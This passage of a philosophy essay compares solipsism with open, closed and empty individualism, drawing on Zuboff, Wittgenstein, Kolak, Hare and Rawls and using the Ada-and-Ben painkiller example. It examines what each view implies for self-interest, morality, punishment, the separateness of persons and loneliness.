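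The critic has a stronger point, which is that Zuboff's argument against the belief in separate subjects could also be used against the belief in other minds. Zuboff explains the belief in separate subjects by evolution. An animal that treats certain future pains and pleasures as its own will look after its body and leave descendants, whether or not those pains and pleasures really have a separate owner. He concludes that the belief "has yet to earn the authority of truth". But an animal that treats its rivals as angry and its young as hungry will predict them well, and would do so equally well if they were zombies. Zuboff thinks most of our other beliefs help us survive because they tend to be true, but the belief in other minds would help us whether or not it was true.

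Zuboff therefore cannot distrust our instincts about separate subjects on these grounds while relying on our instincts about other people's feelings. That is not a reason to think other people feel nothing. A closed individualist faces the same problem, because the evolutionary story does not depend on who owns the experiences. Both need an argument for other minds that does not rely on instinct.

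### What does "mine" mean if everything is mine?

Critics can also object that "mine" has a meaning only because some things are not mine. Wittgenstein discussed a problem of this kind in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), about thirty years before his work on private language. He imagined writing a book called *The World as I Found It*. The book would describe his body and report which parts of it obeyed his will, but it could not mention the subject who had found the world. Similarly, nothing in what we see tells us that an eye is seeing it. Wittgenstein concluded that the subject is not a part of the world but a limit of it. He then made the surprising claim that "solipsism strictly carried out coincides with pure realism". His reasoning may have been something like this:

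1. The solipsist says that the world is my world.
2. The word "my" would mark a difference if some of the world were not mine, or if its owner were one of the things in it.
3. But the solipsist says that all of the world is mine, and no owner appears in it.
4. So we can cross out "my" without removing anything from the description of the world.
5. What remains is the world as a realist would describe it.

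Wittgenstein had been close to a one-self view a few years earlier. In a May 1915 notebook entry, he wrote that there is really only one world soul, which he preferred to call his own soul, and that he thought of other people's souls only as this same soul. He considered the remark a key to how far solipsism is true.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that every experience is mine. If we remove "mine", the remaining claim is that all these experiences exist, including Ada's toothache. That is not solipsism about experiences. But closed individualists believe it too, so open individualism no longer seems distinct from their view. A critic who argues this way has to drop the charge of solipsism and say instead that open individualism is empty.

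A word may be meaningful even if it applies to everything. We understand the materialist claim that everything is made of matter because we know what it would mean for a ghost to exist. "Every experience is mine" could be meaningful in the same way if we could say what an experience that was not mine would be like. Closed individualists think they can say this, because they think Ada's ache is such an experience.

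Zuboff has more trouble here, because he thinks that an experience is mine if it is immediate and that every experience is immediate. "Mine" can then be contrasted only with things that nobody feels, such as the decay in a tooth under anaesthetic, and "Ada's ache is mine" seems to mean little more than that the ache is felt. Kolak's subject is no easier to describe. Edralis reports that Kolak compared it to a blank screen that contributes nothing to the pictures shown on it. Edralis is sympathetic to Kolak but doubts that he and Parfit really disagree, and suggests that claims about "what we really are" serve to direct our attention to one thing and away from another.

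Zuboff's claim that every possible experience is mine does not commit him to conceptual solipsism, the view that I cannot even think of an experience that is not mine. He understands the ordinary view, on which some experiences are not mine, well enough to argue against it, and he starts his argument about the odds of being born by supposing that it is true. He also needs Ben to be able to think of a pain that does not occur in *m*, because otherwise Ben could not understand universalism either.

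The argument from the *Tractatus* helps Ada less than it first appears to, because removing the owner of the world adds no experiences to it. In *Subject*, Heflik finds two conceptions of the self in the book, as the boundary of the world and as the world itself. On either conception, we still have to ask what the world contains. If it contains only what appears in *m*, then crossing out "my" leaves a world with no toothache in it, and a realist about that world has no grounds for saying that Ada's tooth aches. If it contains both patients and what each of them feels, her ache was already there before we crossed out the word.

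### Why the other streams still need an argument

Open individualism claims that every experience has the same subject and that there are experiences outside *m*. A solipsist can accept the first claim, because if Ben's experiences were the only ones, all experiences would trivially have one subject.

Most arguments for open individualism support only this half of the view. Mørch's main argument in Nautilus is explicitly conditional. "If other beings have experiences at all", those experiences must be present in the same way as mine. Zuboff's thought experiment about the two brains assumes that the duplicate brain supports an experience, so Ben's reasoning would be circular if he used it to prove that a brain other than his own can be conscious.

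Ben cannot introspect Ada's ache, even if the ownership claim is right that the ache is his. A critic will infer that it is not his, because he knows his own experiences by introspection. Zuboff replies with a disorder in which damage cuts the visual part of the brain off from the speech centre. The patient says that he is blind, but his eyes fully guide him as he walks around obstacles and handles objects. Zuboff thinks that there is clearly one subject here, who sees but cannot report it. The example is not decisive, because vision might guide the patient's movements without his having any visual experience. But Ben cannot introspect a forgotten dream either, and few people would say that the dream was never his. So he can be unaware of an experience that is his, and must find out about Ada's in some other way.

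Ben cannot deduce that Ada is in pain from the unity of the subject and premises that a solipsist accepts. McCarty imagines a solipsist who uses ordinary sentences but gives them a new meaning. A simple sentence such as "A woman is holding her jaw" is true in the solipsist's sense if that is how things appear to the solipsist. McCarty proves that valid deductions from sentences that are true in this sense lead only to others that are too. He concludes that any successful refutation of solipsism must use some other kind of inference. His result leaves the argument from analogy and inference to the best explanation available, since neither is deductive.

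Zuboff's argument from the odds of being born gives no reason to reject solipsism either. It supports any theory on which I would have existed whoever was born. On one such theory, there are eight billion streams of consciousness, all of them mine. On another, only one human body is ever conscious, and I would have been the subject of its experiences whichever body it was. My existence is equally certain on both theories, so it gives me no reason to prefer the first.

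Universalism may even weaken the argument from analogy slightly. Ben learns more about Ada from the fact that he in particular is conscious than from the fact that somebody is. But a universal subject would have found itself in whichever body was conscious. Zuboff himself compares it to the hotel visitor whom the organisers always lead to somebody who is awake. If Ben is in that position, he has learned only that somebody is conscious, and on the assumptions used earlier, Ada's chance of being conscious is about 91% instead of 97%.

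The ownership claim could help in one way. If a sceptic suggests that Ben's aches depend partly on something only he has, the most natural candidate is his own private subject or soul. If Zuboff is right, experiences do not need a private subject, so Ada's brain would not need one to produce them. But the sceptic could pick something else unique to Ben, such as his exact place of birth. Ben would then have to rely on Chalmers's objection to arbitrary exceptions, which a closed individualist can use just as well.

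## What each view implies for self-interest, morality and loneliness

Suppose Ada is groaning in apparent pain and Ben has a painkiller. If he is a solipsist about experiences, he has no reason to give it to her for her sake, because he thinks she feels no pain. He might still offer it to stop her groaning. If he stamped on her foot, he would think he had harmed nobody.

An epistemological solipsist is in a different position, because she only doubts that others feel anything. A demolition crew would not blow up a building if they thought there was a one in ten chance that somebody was asleep inside. If the solipsist thinks Ada may well be in agony, she has a similar reason to hand over the pill.

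The other views accept that Ada's ache is real, but they differ on how much it should matter to Ben.

### Is my pain worse because it is mine?

Most people think Ben may keep the pill for his own headache even if Ada's toothache is somewhat worse. This is hard to explain if we should always bring about the best outcome we can. Hare (2009), in *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, offers an explanation based on his view that only one person's experiences are present. According to Tawara, in *What is egocentric presentism?*, he defends that view because it shows why favouring oneself is not irrational. McDaniel (2012), in *Caspar Hare, On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects*, reviews the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

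1. Other things being equal, I have reason to prefer my own comfort to other people's.
2. I would have such a reason if my pain made the world worse than an equally intense and lengthy pain of somebody else's, simply because it is mine.
3. That would be arbitrary if the two pains differed only in whose they were.
4. If only my pains are present, there is a further difference between them, which could make mine worse.
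5. So egocentric presentism makes sense of my preference, and this is a reason to believe it.

McDaniel thinks it is absurd to claim that my pain is worse because it is mine, and that we can explain our preference for ourselves without this claim. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, and that producing the best outcome is only one of them. Caring for oneself might be another. Alternatively, people may do more good overall if they pay special attention to themselves. On either explanation, Ben can keep the pill without supposing that his headache is worse for the world than Ada's toothache. Ross's approach can also explain why we may favour our friends. Hare admits that his own argument cannot, because his friends' experiences are as absent as a stranger's.

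In his introduction to the book, Johnston (2009) jokes that readers are lucky because the one special person turns out to be the author. But if Ada reads the book and believes it, she will conclude that she is the special one, so she and Ben will have no common answer to who should have the pill.

### If there is no future me

If empty individualism is true, whoever has Ben's headache tonight will not be the subject now deciding whether to keep the pill. As Mørch points out in Nautilus, egoism then makes no sense, because there is no future self to be selfish for. Ben may still care more about the man who will wake up in his bed than about strangers, but only in the way that people care more about their relatives. Mørch thinks this could make people kinder or make them stop caring about their own futures.

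Pearce has a similar worry in *One for All and All for One*, although he believes that empty individualism is true. He calls it a recipe for "fecklessness, irresponsibility and overly-demanding feats of altruism". He thinks open individualism is false but that believing it would make people more civilised, because they would think that the pig in a bacon sandwich was really themselves.

### Dyson's answer to war

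In the passage that Pearce quotes, Freeman Dyson recalls thinking of Cosmic Unity as a schoolboy in March 1939, when he concluded that he was Churchill, Hitler, Gandhi and everybody else. He expected war to end once people understood that "in killing me you are only killing yourself".

If Dyson was right about the self, Ben does not escape the toothache by keeping the pill, because he feels it in Ada's stream of consciousness. Mørch concludes that the only rational course would be to care about every conscious being's experiences as one's own, and she says it is hard to imagine a stronger argument for compassion.

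But Dyson was too hopeful about war. People often knowingly harm themselves, and David Hume observed that someone seeking revenge may disregard self-interest entirely. A general who believed in Cosmic Unity could also decide that some killing was worthwhile, as a patient might agree to an amputation.

Killing Ada might not even kill the one subject. Zuboff thinks that I live on in every other conscious being, and that it is an illusion that death ends a person. If he is right, my reason not to kill Ada has to be the pain she would feel and the experiences she would miss, not the end of my own existence. Those are good reasons on the ordinary view too.

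Some one-self views do not support Dyson's reasoning. Ada's toothache does not harm Shankara's universal self, so Shankara would need another reason to relieve it. A cosmic mind that contains many subjects gives Ben no selfish reason to help Ada either.

### Kolak's rich man and poor family

Kolak hoped to build an ethics on open individualism. In *Moral Borders* (2004), a chapter of *I Am You*, he started from the ordinary view that persons have rights. On that view, you may not kill a man for his seat on a park bench, but you may kill a fly to sit there undisturbed, because a fly is not a person. Rights of this kind protect people from one another. Kolak argued that if there is only one subject, it has nobody else to owe anything to. He therefore thought we should replace questions about moral duty with questions about rational self-interest, where my interests include those I have as Ada,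 as Ben and as everyone else.

He illustrated this with a rich person whom a poor family asks for shelter. He denied that the rich person must let the family in just because they are all the same person. Someone with two bank accounts likewise has no duty to keep the balances equal, though they may have good reason to move money from one to the other. The right decision depends on the circumstances and on everybody's interests. If the house has empty rooms and the family is freezing, the one subject probably gains much more in warmth than it loses in privacy. If the house is already full of people recovering from an infectious disease, it might lose more than it gains.

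A utilitarian would make much the same calculation, and Kolak called his position "open utilitarianism". Open individualism adds an answer to the egoist, who asks why anyone should care about the family at all. But the answer works only if self-interest extends to lives that I will not remember from this one. To support this, Kolak imagined a disease that erases his memories and personality and then causes terrible pain. Edralis quotes him as saying he would "be afraid of pain, not death". But a closed individualist can say that he fears the pain because it would occur in his own body.

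Zuboff also concludes that altruism would be impossible, because concern for others would be a wider concern for oneself. This seems too strong. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, distinguishes who has a desire from what the desire aims at. When Ben wants Ada's pain to stop, the desire is his, but it aims at her relief, and it would still do so if she turned out to be the same subject as him. Similarly, a woman who donates a raffle prize and then happens to win it has not been selfish.

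### Do individuals still matter?

Thomson replied to Kolak that individuals could matter morally even if there were only one subject. Conscious animals deserve moral consideration although they are not persons, so moral importance does not depend on being a person. He suggested that the interests of individual humans and other conscious beings could be a basis for morality without a universal subject. This seems right, because the man on the bench has a life that would go badly if you killed him, and we can know that without knowing how many subjects there are.

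Zuboff thinks that individual rights and moral responsibility rest on a mistake. He also argues that retributive punishment makes no sense if the criminal and the victim are the same subject. Suppose Ada goes to prison for stealing Ben's wallet. On his view, the subject who lost the wallet also serves the sentence. A believer in retribution could answer that at least the guilty subject is suffering. But everyone would then be the thief, so any innocent person would be just as suitable for prison.

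Empty individualists have the opposite problem, since the subject who took the wallet no longer exists by the time of the trial. On either view, a court could still send Ada to prison to deter other thieves.

### One miserable life for two good ones

Ada accepts some pain in the dentist's chair today so that she will be comfortable tomorrow. If every life is mine, perhaps I should also accept one miserable life in return for two much better ones. Suppose we can measure how well three lives go, with a negative number for a life that contains more bad than good:

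| Arrangement | Ada | Ben | Receptionist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lives | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Ada's life sacrificed | −20 | 30 | 30 | 40 |

A utilitarian who wants the highest total will prefer the second arrangement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that this reasoning ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats a choice that affects many people as if it affected only one. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* says that the standard interpretation of this complaint is about compensation. Ada's comfort tomorrow compensates her for her pain today, but Ben's happiness does not compensate her for her misery. As Robert Nozick wrote of someone in her position, "He does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

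Utilitarians can reply that Ben and the receptionist each have only one life too, and lose a great deal if Ada is spared. But Steuwer argues in *One by One* that the separateness of persons is fundamental to morality, because each of us matters individually.

If open individualism is true, Nozick's complaint fails because the choice affects only one subject. That subject lives Ada's life and the other two lives, and so gains 40 in return for losing 30.

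But it does not follow that we may ruin Ada's life. Even someone choosing only for themselves need not aim for the highest total. A person could reasonably refuse a year of agony followed by two wonderful years, and could refuse the same trade when the agony and the wonderful years fall in different lives. Some people also think no number of cured headaches could justify torturing somebody, and they can still think so if one subject has all the headaches and suffers the torture.

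Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. A cautious person might reject the second arrangement because they would have a one in three chance of being Ada. An open individualist believes they are certain to live all three lives, so they cannot object that the arrangement is risky, though they may still object to living Ada's life.

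The comparison with the dentist is also imperfect because Ada's comfort tomorrow will come in the same stream of consciousness as the drilling, whereas nothing in her stream would ever make up for a ruined life. Kolak could answer that this does not matter, because if he would fear a pain that came after total amnesia, he should also welcome a pleasure after it.

The other difference is that Ada has agreed to the drilling. Suppose she refuses to give up her happiness and Ben thinks she should. If they are one subject, the same subject has both refused and agreed, and we cannot tell which decision counts by asking who made it. An open individualist needs some rule for such conflicts. One obvious rule is that nobody may ruin a person's life without that person's consent, but this closely resembles the individual right that was supposed to rest on a mistake. Zuboff thinks we should show some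 concern for people's individual aspirations because their happiness depends on them, even though he considers those aspirations deeply mistaken.

### Is the one subject lonely?

Mørch counts near-eternal life among the benefits of a shared self. The drawbacks she mentions are that I would experience every horror anyone ever suffers, and that I might feel a "deep cosmic loneliness" because there would be nobody else.

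The last survivor of a nuclear war would be lonely in the ordinary way because she would have nobody to talk to, even if closed individualism were true and there had once been billions of other subjects. An open individualist in a crowded city can talk to people who surprise him, disagree with him and understand him, and each of them experiences the conversation from another side. If he still feels lonely, he misses a second subject rather than company. A solipsist about experiences would have neither company nor a second subject.

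Love might seem to require a second subject. Moran argues that in self-love, loving and being loved would be the same thing, which leaves no room for the recognition and reciprocity that people want from those they love. He quotes the poet James Richardson, who found "self-love" a strange name because it "feels neither like loving someone, nor like being loved".

If Ada and Ben are one subject, Ben's love for Ada is in a sense self-love, but it lacks the features Moran describes. Ben can love Ada without being loved in return, and he may spend months wondering how she feels. If she loves him, that is a separate fact about her stream, and it can be wonderful news to him. Recognition and reciprocity seem to need two points of view rather than two subjects.

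Some people will still feel that something is missing. If Ben received affectionate letters and then discovered that he had written them while sleepwalking, he would be disappointed, and perhaps an open individualist should be disappointed by every love letter. But part of Ben's disappointment would be that nobody with a different life and their own opinions had come to care for him. Ada has a different life and her own opinions, so a letter from her would give him much of what he had hoped for.

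Gratitude depends more on motives. Suppose Ada is in pain but lets Ben see the dentist first because she can tell he is frightened. He has reason to thank her even if open individualism is true, since she acted out of kindness and expected no gain. He would have less to thank her for if she believed open individualism and gave up her turn only because she expected to enjoy his relief herself.
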